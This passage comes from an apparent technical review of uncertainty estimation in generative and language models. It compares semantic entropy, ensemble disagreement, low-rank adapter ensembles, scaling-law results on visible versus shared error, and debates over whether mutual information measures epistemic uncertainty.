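On the damped waves, the series left after filtering by last-layer uncertainty were easier to distinguish from real ones than the unfiltered set. FLARE with random weights did best on every task, although the paper's text gives its result on the damped waves as 76.2% instead of 85.0%. All three datasets came from simple formulas, and the ADM image model has more than 5,000 times as many weights as the largest network in these tests. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to extend the method to images and other higher-dimensional data.

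### Is the last layer enough?

The objection to last-layer methods is that changing the last layer only recombines features that earlier layers have already computed. If the earlier layers give an unfamiliar input features similar to those of familiar inputs, different last-layer weights may all treat it as familiar. Wan and colleagues raise a similar objection. Gupta and colleagues also compared the methods on a problem small enough to use the curvature of the whole network. FLARE's scores closely followed the whole-network calculation, while BayesDiff's did not.

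In the time-series experiments, the restricted version of FLARE did much better than BayesDiff on the sine waves and chirps, although both vary only last-layer weights. That restriction therefore does not fully explain BayesDiff's weaker results. The two methods treat the sampler's noise differently, so separating that noise from uncertainty about the weights may matter as much as which weights vary.

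The method of Jazbec and colleagues differs from both of those baselines because it compares the content of finished images. Their ImageNet results show that varying less than 0.004% of the weights can be enough to identify many poor images. They adopted this approximation because the models are so large, and they suggest that a better posterior, perhaps one that also includes the first layer, could improve detection. The method relies on CLIP, which limits it to natural images, so it could not have been used on FLARE's time series.

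Both methods probably understate the total uncertainty. Under a Laplace approximation, holding some weights fixed cannot raise the estimated variance, and FLARE also holds most weights fixed. The understatement is harmless if a user only wants to discard the worst images and the ranking stays about the same. It would matter in the physicists' goodness-of-fit test, where an ordinary fitting error can be mistaken for a discovery if the error bars are too narrow.

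## Do the token probabilities of language models have the same ambiguity?

A language model is an autoregressive generative model of text. It computes the exact likelihood of an answer to a prompt by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens, all computed with a single set of weights. When the model spreads its probability over several next tokens, the next token may be inherently unpredictable or the model may not have learned enough to predict it, and the probabilities look the same in both cases.

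### A coin toss and a half-remembered date

Suppose we ask a model for the result of a fair coin toss, and then ask whether a small-town bridge opened in 1871 or 1874, a fact that appeared too rarely in the training text for the model to learn it. In both cases the model gives each answer a probability of 0.5, so the entropy is 0.693 nats. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) points out that no extra context or training data could improve on 50% for a fair coin. One good source on the bridge could raise the probability of the right year to almost 100%.

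Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, created both situations by training a small model, with about 100 million parameters, on artificial questions with two possible answers. For some questions, they chose the answer at random once and kept it fixed, so the model could in principle memorise it. For others, they drew a new answer every time the question appeared. In the examples they show, the trained model gave the two answers about equal probability for both types of question.

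They then gave the model each question twice in one prompt, with an answer after the first copy. If the question had a fixed answer, the model now favoured the one in the prompt, even when it was wrong. If the answer was random, the prediction stayed the same. The model had therefore learned to distinguish the two types of question, although its predictions without the added answer did not show this. The distinction was easy to learn because the first digit of every question marked its type, and ordinary text has no such label.

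Language adds a third source of spread, because one answer can have many wordings. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model writing about a product's price. After "$1," the model gives high probability to both "699" and "499", which contradict each other. After "$1,699 with", it may divide its probability between "an" and "the", which hardly affects the meaning. Both splits raise the entropy of the next token.

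### Removing differences in wording

Semantic entropy, which *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced, removes the spread caused by wording. The method samples several answers from one model, groups those with the same meaning and computes the entropy over the groups:

SE(x) = −Σ p(c|x) log p(c|x)

Here p(c|x) is the total probability of the answers in group c. Two answers belong to the same group if a separate language model classifies each as implying the other.

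Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.25 to each of "1871", "It opened in 1871", "1874" and "It opened in 1874". The entropy over these four answers is 1.386 nats, and grouping them by meaning lowers it to 0.693. If the model has two equally likely wordings for each outcome of a fair coin flip, grouping lowers the entropy by the same amount. Grouping therefore removes the entropy due to wording, but the remaining entropy could still come from either the model's lack of knowledge or chance.

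*Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) formally splits uncertainty about meaning into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. Semantic entropy is exactly the aleatoric part, the spread in meaning that remains when the weights are fixed. The epistemic part requires an average over the posterior, which is very hard to estimate for a model with billions of weights. Semantic entropy does not account for other plausible models. It measures ignorance only if we assume that each question has one correct answer, so that any spread in meaning must come from missing knowledge.

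Dentan and colleagues' method needs a similar assumption. It gives a high score when likely next tokens contradict each other, based on the words that surround them in Wikipedia. Of the claims it flagged most strongly, 78% were wrong, compared with 69% for the best earlier method. But "heads" and "tails" also contradict each other, so a coin toss would get a high score even though its uncertainty doesn't come from ignorance.

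Many standard tests use questions with a single correct answer, and the spread of answers works well on these. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He and colleagues, 2025) compared agreement among repeated answers with a score based on token probabilities. It used AUROC, which is the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one. For Llama 3 8B, the AUROC on school mathematics problems was 89.1% for agreement and 69.4% for token probabilities. On factual questions, it was 74.5% for agreement and 52.0% for token probabilities.

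The assumption fails when questions have several valid answers. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) found that current uncertainty scores work well on unambiguous questions but are close to random on ambiguous ones. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) explains that their test estimates the true probability of each valid answer by counting how often it appears near the question's keywords in large collections of text. These counts are only a rough substitute for true probabilities, but they do not depend on the model being tested.

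Nan and colleagues illustrate ambiguity with the question of who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. Some sampled answers named Robert Borden, who served until July, and others named Arthur Meighen, who took over then. Both are correct, so the answers vary because the question is ambiguous. Nan and colleagues had a second language model read ten answers to each question and diagnose why the answers varied. Clarifying the question greatly reduced the variation when the diagnosis was ambiguity, but had little effect when it was missing knowledge.

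### Ten translation models

An ensemble allows models to be compared, which semantic entropy does not. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, trained ten English-to-German translation models from different random starting weights and treated them as samples from the posterior. Mutual information applies to whole translations as it does to class labels, but the number of possible translations grows exponentially with their length, so Malinin and Gales averaged the mutual information of single tokens along the most likely translations.

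They also introduced reverse mutual information, which swaps the two distributions in the KL divergence:

mutual information = average over m of KL(pₘ ‖ p̄)

reverse mutual information = average over m of KL(p̄ ‖ pₘ)

Here pₘ is one model's prediction and p̄ is the ensemble's average. For the earlier pair of models that predicted (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), mutual information is 0.368 nats and the reverse measure is 0.511. If the predictions sharpen to (0.999, 0.001) and (0.001, 0.999), mutual information rises only to 0.685, but the reverse measure rises to 2.76. The reverse measure has no upper limit, because it grows large when a model gives almost no probability to an outcome that is likely under the ensemble's average. Estimating it for whole translations also takes less computation, because it needs only translations from the combined ensemble, not separate ones from each member.

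The table shows how well each score separated unusual inputs from ordinary English sentences.

| Input to the English-to-German ensemble | Total uncertainty | Mutual information | Reverse mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| English with scrambled word order | 82.9% | 96.7% | 96.5% |
| French | 27.1% | 65.2% | 79.6% |
| German | 40.8% | 76.1% | 89.2% |

When given French or German text, the models often copied it to the output with high confidence. Total uncertainty, the entropy of the averaged prediction, was therefore usually lower for a language the ensemble had never learned to translate than for ordinary English. Image models similarly give high likelihoods to house numbers. Disagreement between the translation models still identified many of the French and German inputs.

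The result depends on how the ensemble combines its members. The ensemble in the table averages their probabilities at each token. Bayesian averaging of whole sentences instead multiplies the token probabilities within each model and then averages the products, because one set of weights produces the whole sentence. With this more principled method, the AUROC of mutual information on French fell to 23.4%, although reverse mutual information still reached 80.7%.

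Disagreement was less useful than total uncertainty for finding bad translations. Malinin and Gales measured this with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 100% if an uncertainty score ranks translations perfectly by quality and 0% if it is uninformative. For German, total uncertainty reached 45.8% and the best measure of disagreement reached 28.9%. A bad translation can result from a hard sentence or from missing knowledge, and total uncertainty includes the uncertainty from both.

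An ensemble can distinguish the bridge from the coin only if its members favour different years. If each model has half learned the date and gives both years a probability of 0.5, the mutual information is zero, just as it is for the coin. The method assumes that models trained from different random initial weights will make different predictions when they lack knowledge.

### Asking again with an answer in the prompt

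In *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*, Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) prompt one model repeatedly instead of using several models. They add the model's earlier answers to the prompt and ask the question again. If correct answers are independent random draws, like coin tosses, an earlier answer should not change the next prediction. They measure epistemic uncertainty as the mutual information between successive answers.

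For the coin, the probability of heads should stay at 0.5 after an answer of "heads", so the mutual information is zero. If an answer of "1871" raises the probability of 1871 from 0.5 to 0.9, and "1874" has the same effect on 1874, the mutual information is again 0.368 nats. An image model with fixed weights cannot distinguish these two cases, but a language model can, because the first answer becomes part of the context for the second.

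The method thus uses the model's response to a given answer as a substitute for the other plausible models. This assumes that the model repeats the answer because of epistemic uncertainty, and not just because text often repeats itself. Training a model to predict pairs of answers would make joint prediction part of its objective, so the method would not have to rely on repetition.

Ahdritz and colleagues tried a related test on ordinary text. They took the small model's most likely next tokens, placed each in a repeated copy of the prompt and measured how far the entropy fell. With LLaMA models, the size of this drop predicted with an AUROC of 61% to 71% whether a larger model would be confident, compared with 52% to 56% for the original entropy. With Pythia models, it did little better than guessing. The LLaMA result also depended on a marker between the two copies to signal a new document,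 and without one the AUROC fell to 56%.

*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) uses coin prompts to separate a model's prediction from the evidence behind it, a distinction Peirce drew with his beans. One prompt instructs the model to assume a given probability of heads, another states that this probability is known exactly, and a third instructs the model to use it whatever the observed tosses show. All three call for the same prediction of the next toss, but only the third explicitly instructs the model to ignore later evidence.

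### A larger model as the reference

For their main experiment, Ahdritz and colleagues used a larger model as a substitute for the truth. They selected tokens for which the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits, then ran the larger model on the same text. They labelled the small model's uncertainty epistemic if the larger model was almost certain of the next token, and aleatoric if the larger model was about as uncertain as the small one. Uncertainty about the word after "Vänern is the largest lake in" should therefore be labelled epistemic, and uncertainty about the word after "Vänern is" should be labelled aleatoric.

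They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the small model's internal activations, to predict the label without access to the larger model. With LLaMA 7B as the small model and LLaMA 30B as the larger one, the probe reached an AUROC of 94% on new Wikipedia articles, while the best threshold on the small model's entropy reached 54%. A probe trained only on Wikipedia still reached 82% on computer code. Information about the type of uncertainty was therefore present in the activations but missing from the entropy of the next-token probabilities.

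These figures come from an easier task than a user would face, because the researchers left out tokens for which the larger model had intermediate entropy. Including them lowered the accuracy from about 85% to about 75% in a test with LLaMA 65B as the larger model. The method also assumes that the larger model has little epistemic uncertainty of its own. If neither model has learned when the bridge opened, the label will be aleatoric, and the probe will learn to treat the missing date as inherently random.

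### Low-rank adapters

Training several large language models from scratch is too expensive for most researchers. A cheaper ensemble keeps one trained model frozen and adds small trainable parts called low-rank adapters. Member k has the weights

θₖ = θ_base + BₖAₖ

where Aₖ and Bₖ are matrices with far fewer entries than the weights they modify. Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, trained five adapters on the model Qwen3-8B and treated them as samples from a posterior. At each token, they computed the mutual information from the five adapters' predictions. Most tokens in a computer program are routine, such as brackets and indentation, and the adapters agree on them. Riaz and colleagues therefore scored each program by its average over the 7% of tokens with the most disagreement.

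One experiment used the score to guide a search for better solutions to mathematical problems, rewarding the model for trying programs on which the adapters disagreed. The best solution improved slightly on three of four problems. For example, the sum of the radii in a packing of 26 circles rose from 2.6302 to 2.6359. Each result comes from a single run. The adapters also became almost identical within two passes of training unless an extra term in the objective kept them apart, so some of the disagreement may reflect that term more than gaps in the data. The experiment is evidence that disagreement can help a search, but it did not test whether the score is high for facts the model has not learned.

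Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) came closer to such a check in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*. For each question from the trivia dataset TriviaQA, they obtained five answers by each of three methods and used the semantic entropy of each set of five to predict whether the model would answer wrongly.

| Source of the five answers | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Five adapters with different random seeds | 49.9% | 49.8% |
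| Random sampling from one model | 73.1% | 63.6% |
| Five paraphrases of the question | 70.5% | 76.1% |

The adapter ensemble did no better than guessing. One likely reason is that all the adapters share the frozen model, which contains most of the factual knowledge. Gemma 3 27B consistently answered "The Gangster" when asked for Walter Matthau's first film, but the correct answer was "The Kentuckian". If such an error is in the frozen weights, all five adapters may repeat it. However, the comparison does not directly test Riaz and colleagues' score, because it used only one complete answer from each adapter, not the full token probabilities.

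Researchers disagree about why a model's answers vary between paraphrases of a question. Taparia and colleagues attribute the variation to ambiguity in the question. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) treats the same kind of variation as epistemic uncertainty, with each paraphrase standing in for another plausible model. The paraphrases are supposed to mean the same thing, so a change in the answer shows that the model is sensitive to wording. That sensitivity could come from missing knowledge or from an unclear question.

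### Comparing a model with an ideal version of itself

Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, define epistemic uncertainty without a posterior. They compare the model's next-token distribution p with the true distribution p*:

−Σ p* log p = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

The left side is the total uncertainty, which is 0.693 for both the coin and the bridge. The entropy H(p*) is the aleatoric part, and the KL term is the epistemic part. For the coin, the true distribution is (0.5, 0.5), so the entropy is 0.693 and the KL term is zero. For the bridge, the true distribution gives one year a probability of 1, so the entropy is zero and the KL term is 0.693.

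Nobody knows p*, so Bakman and colleagues replace it with the output of the same model after a perfect prompt, meaning the one instruction that would bring its predictions closest to the truth on average. Finding that prompt is impossible in practice, but they prove a bound:

KL(p* ‖ p) ≤ 2‖W‖ · ‖h* − h‖

Here h and h* are the final internal activations of the actual model and the ideally prompted model, and W is the matrix that turns activations into token scores. A small gap between h and h* therefore guarantees a small KL term.

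The ideal activations are also unknown. For questions about a supplied document, Bakman and colleagues assume that three features account for most of the gap: relying on the document instead of memory, understanding it, and answering honestly. They use a small number of labelled examples to find a direction in the activations for each feature, then combine the three measurements into one score. This score improved the prediction rejection ratio by up to 16 points over methods that use no labels and up to 13 points over methods trained on the same labels.

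These gains show that the score predicts errors well on this task. They are weaker evidence that it measures the KL term, because the step from the bound to three features is a hypothesis. The ideal model also has the same weights as the actual one, and a single prompt for all questions could not contain every fact missing from those weights. If the weights do not determine when the bridge opened, the ideal model may be as uncertain as the actual one, and the gap between them will not reflect the missing knowledge. This problem is smaller when the supplied document contains the answer.

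### Is calibration enough?

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that tokens it gives a 70% probability are correct 70% of the time. Ahdritz and colleagues describe large language models as remarkably well calibrated when they answer questions. A user who only wants to know whether to trust an answer may then not need to separate ignorance from chance, just as the buyer of a ticket on a single coin toss did not.

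Some evidence supports this view. Total uncertainty was the best guide to bad translations in Malinin and Gales's experiments. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) predicted whether five language models would solve mathematics and logic problems correctly. Features based on ordinary entropy reached an AUROC of up to 78%, slightly better than features based on an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

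The distinction matters when the user can look answers up, just as it does when a system can pass difficult cases to an expert. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, half about future coin tosses and half about dates like the bridge's, and gives every answer a probability of 50%. It is perfectly calibrated and gets about 500 right. If the user has time to try looking up 500 answers and chooses them at random, about 625 of the 1,000 will be right, because the future tosses can't be looked up. If the user can tell which questions are about missing knowledge and looks up only those, about 750 will be right.

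Calibration is also a weak requirement. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that ignores the context and always predicts each word at its overall frequency in the language. This model is fully calibrated but misses all the information the context provides about the next word. For a calibrated model, the paper equates this missing information with epistemic uncertainty.

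A model that is calibrated on average can still give individual answers that are confident and wrong. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) examined the 5% of cases in which a model's repeated answers varied least. Among these, disagreement with other language models was significantly higher when the answer was wrong. The method treats the other models as plausible alternatives to the first and assumes that they do not share its error. The difference in disagreement between right and wrong answers was smaller when the first model's own answers varied widely, so comparing models helped most where a single model's probabilities did not indicate uncertainty.

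## How much of a model's ignorance do ensembles and posteriors miss?

Suppose a coin alternates strictly between heads and tails, but every model an observer considers treats the flips as independent. After 2,000 flips, the observer has counted 1,000 heads and 1,000 tails. All the plausible models now give heads a probability of about 0.5 on the next flip, and the mutual information is only 0.00025 nats. By this measure the observer has almost nothing left to learn, yet anyone who noticed the pattern could predict every flip.

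A model family is misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the true distribution. More data makes misspecification harder to notice, because the posterior narrows around a wrong answer. Wimmer and colleagues count misspecification as a source of epistemic uncertainty but note that researchers often leave it out because it is hard to treat formally.

A neural network that is too small for its task has the same problem. All networks of that size will make some of the same errors, so an ensemble of them will not disagree about those errors. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, November 2026) estimates the size of this shared error.

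### Splitting a language model's loss

Let p be the true distribution of the next token in a given context and q the model's prediction. The model's loss L is the average of −log q(y) over real text, where y is the token that actually comes next. It splits in the same way as the total uncertainty that Bakman and colleagues defined for a single prediction:

L = average of H(p) + average of KL(p ‖ q)

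The first term is the irreducible loss, E, which even a perfect model would incur, and the second is the reducible loss. For the alternating coin, the irreducible loss is zero and the observer's reducible loss is 0.693 nats.

Calibration connects the reducible loss to epistemic uncertainty. Consider all the contexts in which a calibrated model makes the same prediction q. The next tokens in those contexts occur with exactly the frequencies in q, so the model's average loss there is the entropy of q. Over all contexts, the loss therefore equals the average entropy of the predictions, and

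average of H(q) = E + I(next token; context | prediction)

The last term is the information about the next token that the context contains but the prediction leaves out. The observer of the alternating coin is perfectly calibrated, since half the flips land heads. But the previous flip determines the next one, so the missing information is 0.693 nats. Similarly, the earlier model that knows only word frequencies is calibrated but leaves out information from the context.

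If a model is not calibrated, its reducible loss also includes calibration error. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues looked for this error by adjusting the predictions of 45 public language models without using the context. The best adjustments lowered the loss by less than 0.34%. A more flexible adjustment might reveal more error, so the test gives only a lower limit on the calibration error.

### Visible and invisible ignorance

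The researchers then combine the members of an ensemble by averaging their log probabilities and rescaling the result to add up to one. The combined prediction never has a higher loss than the members have on average. The difference is called the spread, and it divides the members' reducible loss into two parts:

average member loss − E = spread + (combined loss − E)

The spread among the members' predictions is the part of the ignorance we can measure without knowing the right answer, because it equals the average KL divergence from the combined prediction to each member's prediction. The rest is the error that remains in the combined prediction, which we can't measure without the right answer.

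Suppose two models predict when a small-town bridge opened. One gives 1871 a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, and both put the rest on 1874. Whichever year is correct, the models' average loss is 1.204 nats and the loss of their combined prediction is 0.693. The spread is the difference, 0.511. The bridge has one opening date, so the irreducible loss is zero and the spread accounts for 42% of the models' ignorance. If the same two predictions were about a fair coin, the irreducible loss would be 0.693 and the spread would account for all of the models' ignorance. If both models gave each year a probability of 0.5, the spread would be zero and would miss all their ignorance about the bridge.

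Mutual information misses the same errors because the standard formula counts the members' average entropy as aleatoric, and that average includes any ignorance the members share. Mutual information and the spread are almost equal when the members' predictions are close together, and both fell at similar rates as the models grew.

### Disagreement falls more slowly than shared error

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the spread in 72 groups of public models, with up to 671 billion parameters per model. The cleanest comparisons come from three families, Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi, whose developers released several models that differ only in their random seed. For Qwen, the researchers paired models of similar size from two generations. They also trained their own small models, with 0.86 million to 170 million parameters, to predict text one character at a time. The main test text came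 from web pages collected in August 2026, so the models were less likely to have trained on it.

Both parts of the reducible loss fell approximately as a power of the number of parameters, N. For example, an exponent of 0.2 means that the part is proportional to N^−0.2.

| Models | Exponent, visible part | Exponent, invisible part | Projected visible share at a trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
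| Pythia | 0.200 | 0.285 | 19% (12–23%) |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 0.162 | 0.240 | 17% (10–20%) |
| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 0.152 | 0.256 | 19% (11–23%) |
| Qwen pairs | 0.118 | 0.276 | 33% (17–42%) |
| Delphi | 0.200 | 0.326 | 20% (11–25%) |
| Character models | 0.082 | 0.170 | 13% (11–14%) |

With the Delphi exponents, a tenfold increase in parameters would reduce the visible part to 63% of its size and the invisible part to 47%. The invisible part falls faster in every family, so the visible share grows. From the smallest Delphi models (447 million parameters) to the largest (9.7 billion), the spread roughly halved, the estimated reducible loss fell by about two thirds, and the visible share rose from 9% to 14%.

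In the ensembles whose members differed only in their seeds, still only 5% to 15% of the average reducible loss appeared as disagreement. These figures assume the highest irreducible loss that the researchers consider plausible, which makes the visible share as large as possible. They also include a correction that estimates the spread of a much larger ensemble.

In the character models, disagreement hardly changed once the training data exceeded 25 bytes per parameter, whereas in the earlier Gaussian example it kept falling as the data grew. A network's disagreement with its copies is therefore a poor guide to how much data it was trained on.

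The subject of the text mattered more. The spread could be several times higher on chess games, folk tunes, chemical notation and computer-checked proofs than on ordinary web text. A measure of ignorance should rise on such specialised material if the models saw little of it in training, but the researchers do not know how much they saw.

### The result depends on an unknown quantity

Nobody knows how predictable text would be to a perfect model. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated the loss such a model would still have, called the irreducible loss, by fitting curves to the losses of models of different sizes. Their best estimate is 0.317 nats per byte, with a range from 0.260 to 0.334. The upper limit is the lowest loss of any model they tested, because the irreducible loss cannot be higher than that.

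The estimate of irreducible loss affects the visible share but not the exponents for the spread. If the irreducible loss were zero, the whole loss would count as ignorance, and the visible share would shrink as models grew because the loss falls more slowly than the spread. Zero is implausible, since it would require text to be perfectly predictable. For the public families, the trend changes direction at an irreducible loss between 0.14 and 0.20 nats per byte. The estimated range lies above that point for every family, but it comes from a fit to a limited set of models.

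The projections to a trillion parameters also assume that the invisible part of the reducible loss follows a power law. A power law for the total reducible loss fits the data almost equally well, but it would eventually push the visible share above 100%, which is impossible. Neither fit is therefore a safe guide to models much larger than those tested.

### Does disagreement appear in the right places?

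Even if disagreement between models reveals only a small share of their ignorance, it could still be useful if it were highest where they were most ignorant. To test this, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a larger model as a substitute for the truth. For each context, they estimated the smaller models' ignorance as the KL divergence from the larger model's prediction to theirs. They then tried to predict it from the smaller models' disagreement, from the entropy of one model's prediction, and from a linear probe of one model's internal activations.

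The table gives the share of variation each method explained for the largest ensemble tested in each family. A negative value means the method did worse than always guessing the average.

| Models | Spread | Entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| DataDecide | 0.27 | 0.13 | −0.08 |
| Qwen | 0.54 | 0.10 | −1.35 |
| Delphi | 0.35 | 0.12 | −1.59 |

Disagreement was the best guide in all four families, but its advantage over entropy appeared only in the larger models. In the small character models, entropy did better at every size. The probe adapts the method of Ahdritz and colleagues, whose probe separated two types of uncertainty very well. This one had to predict an exact amount after training on only about 1,500 contexts, so its failure is weak evidence about probes in general.

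As in Ahdritz and colleagues' experiment, the test misses any ignorance that the larger model shares. This is a particular concern for Qwen and Delphi, because their reference models came from the same families as the tested models.

### The cost of shared training

To save computation, many methods let the members of an ensemble share most of their training. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the effect by training character models together up to a certain point and then continuing with the remaining data in different orders. If the members share a fraction f of their training, the fraction of the spread they lose is approximately

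0.857 × f^0.445

Branching halfway through training therefore loses about 63% of the spread that independently trained models would have, and for a pair of models it saves only a quarter of the computation. Branching with a tenth of the training left loses about 82%.

These percentages come from the fitted curve. The researchers branched after 0.5%, 2.5%, 12.5% and 62.5% of training and ran only one continuation for each point and model size. The earliest branches kept almost all of the spread, so the loss comes from sharing the later stages of training. On a separate sample of educational web pages, branches from the latest point kept 25% to 38% of the spread.

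Ensembles of low-rank adapters, whose members share one frozen model, lost more of the spread found among independent models. Pairs of adapters added at the latest branching point kept only 9% to 18% of it. This may help explain why the five adapters tested by Taparia and colleagues were no better than chance at predicting which answers were wrong. However, the adapters in the two studies had different tasks, and the character models were thousands of times smaller than modern language models.

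Rewarding the members for disagreeing does not solve the problem. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues added such a reward in training one of the two branches, the spread more than doubled, but the members' average loss rose by 93% to 106% of the added spread. Most of the new disagreement came from making a model worse, and the combined prediction barely improved. The same could be true of the extra term that Riaz and colleagues needed to keep their adapters apart.

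The result also matters for methods such as SWAG and the Laplace approximation, which approximate a posterior around one trained network. These methods describe variations on a single solution, while independent training runs can reach quite different ones. Gillis and Trappenberg conclude from their survey that methods that explore several separate solutions consistently give the strongest uncertainty estimates.

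### Random seeds and missing data

Even an ensemble of independently trained networks can miss uncertainty due to the choice of training data, because its members usually train on the same examples. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates separate the effect of the random seed from the effect of the data with the bootstrap, which simulates new samples by randomly reweighting the original one.

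One method creates several reweighted versions of a training set and trains an ensemble of classifiers on each. Disagreement within an ensemble comes from random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. Disagreement between the averaged predictions of different ensembles comes from the data. The two add up to the total mutual information.

| Task | Training examples | Data effect relative to seed effect |
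|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | 0.11 |
| ImageNet photographs | 1.28 million | 0.30 |
| News articles | 120,000 | 0.37 |
| Skin lesions | 900 | 0.66 |

The effect of the random seed was larger in every task. An ordinary ensemble trained on the full dataset ranked inputs in almost the same order as the seed effect did, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. Jain and Bates take this to explain why ensembles work well, since they capture most of the total. They suggest that a larger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than additional data would.

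The same numbers support a less favourable reading, because an ordinary ensemble leaves out the data effect, the part that depends most directly on having too few examples. The omission was most serious for skin lesions, where the data effect made up roughly 40% of the total. Skin lesions had the smallest training set, and they are the case where a doctor would most need to know about missing evidence.

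Jain and Bates also prove that, with enough data, the bootstrap gives the same mutual information as exact Bayesian inference. The proof assumes that some parameter setting matches the truth, which they accept is doubtful for neural networks. This assumption also rules out errors that all ensemble members share.

### Why larger networks agree more

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) describes another way disagreement can shrink without any gain in knowledge. Suppose someone trains many networks, divides them into groups and averages the predictions within each group. If the networks vary independently, the average of twelve has a twelfth of the variance of a single network. Larger groups therefore agree more closely with each other, and infinitely large ones would agree completely, even though the networks within each group still disagree.

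Kirsch demonstrated this by grouping 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. As the groups grew from one network to twelve, the mutual information between groups on SVHN house numbers fell towards zero. The AUROC for detecting the house numbers also fell, but slowly.

Kirsch suggests that a wide network may behave like such a group, because each layer averages the outputs of many units. In ensembles of ten small networks trained on MNIST, wider networks disagreed less about digits, clothes and house numbers alike, while their accuracy hardly changed. The amount of disagreement became less meaningful, but its ranking of inputs did not get worse, since the AUROC for distinguishing digits from clothes improved slightly.

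Kirsch looked for hidden disagreement in one wide network by selecting ten subsets of its weights that were as different as possible while still classifying digits well. These ten smaller networks disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained ones. This is consistent with averaging inside the network, but Kirsch acknowledges that it does not prove averaging is the cause. Selecting for difference may also have created some of the disagreement.

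In language models, disagreement also fell with size, but the estimated shared error fell faster. Low disagreement in a large model can therefore reflect real knowledge, hidden variation or a shared mistake, and disagreement alone does not show which.

### Must an exact posterior be uncertain far from the data?

D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, argue that even the exact posterior can give confident predictions for inputs far from the training data. The approximations to the posterior that researchers often blame for poor uncertainty estimates may therefore not be the only cause.

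They imagine a learner with only two hypotheses, g and h, which make different predictions for every input. The training data cover a small range of inputs but are enough to rule out h, leaving only g. The learner then has no epistemic uncertainty, even about inputs nothing like the training data. This confidence is justified if one of the hypotheses had to be true, but if neither is, the learner will be just as confident and may be badly wrong.

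Real networks can represent far more than two functions, so D'Angelo and Henning examined what their posteriors look like. They used the fact that a network with random weights becomes a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, as its layers become infinitely wide. For a Gaussian process with simple noise, the posterior can be calculated exactly. Its behaviour depends on the kernel, a formula for how strongly the prior links the function's values at two inputs x and x′. One common choice is

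k(x, x′) = exp(−|x − x′|² / (2l²))

where l sets how quickly the link weakens with distance. With this kernel, the uncertainty starts at the same level everywhere and falls only near training examples. The amount by which it falls resembles a kernel density estimate, so high uncertainty marks regions with little data. D'Angelo and Henning expect the resemblance to break down when inputs have many dimensions.

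Common network designs correspond to other kernels. For networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, the prior uncertainty varies with the input, and the posterior uncertainty followed the location of the data much less closely. After training on 1,000 images of two kinds of digit, an infinitely wide ReLU network was much more uncertain about one new digit than about one picture of clothing. The researchers chose the most uncertain digit and the least uncertain item of clothing, so the comparison shows that such reversals occur but not how often.

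In small problems, networks of ordinary width with weights sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo behaved much like the infinitely wide ones. The same network fitted the training data well under two different priors over its weights, but its uncertainty away from that data differed greatly between the two.

D'Angelo and Henning also found that predicting well can conflict with being uncertain far from the data. They generated data from a repeating pattern and compared the kernel above with a periodic kernel, which builds in repetition. The periodic kernel had about half the error on new data (0.014 compared with 0.029), but its uncertainty stayed low far outside the range of the training data because it extends the pattern learned there to all other inputs.

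Their experiments concern networks that predict an output from an input, not models of the input's density, but the posterior over a generative model's weights depends on its architecture and prior in the same way. Fitting the training data does not guarantee that models will disagree elsewhere. Premise 3 of Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato's argument, that plausible models differ most on inputs unlike the training data, is therefore partly an assumption about the prior.

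### Is mutual information a sound measure?

Researchers also disagree about what to calculate from an ensemble or posterior. Wimmer and colleagues accept the mathematics of mutual information but deny that it measures ignorance. Besides their example of a coin of unknown bias, they object that mutual information changes when all the predictions shift by the same amount. If two models give an event probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, their mutual information is 0.020 nats. If both probabilities fall by 0.4, to 0 and 0.2, it rises to 0.075 nats.

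Jain and Bates regard this behaviour as reasonable. For an outcome with two possibilities and plenty of training data, they show that mutual information is approximately

v / (2p(1 − p))

where v is the variance of the predicted probability and p is the true probability. The same variance counts for more when the outcome is nearly certain, because there is less chance involved and more of the uncertainty could be removed by learning.

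Kirsch gives a related defence. Mutual information is how much learning the parameters is expected to reduce uncertainty about an outcome, which makes it useful for choosing what data to collect. In Wimmer and colleagues' coin example, learning the bias removes all the uncertainty only if the coin always lands the same way up; otherwise each flip is still random. On this view, mutual information correctly measures the value of information, but Wimmer and colleagues want a measure of how little the learner knows.

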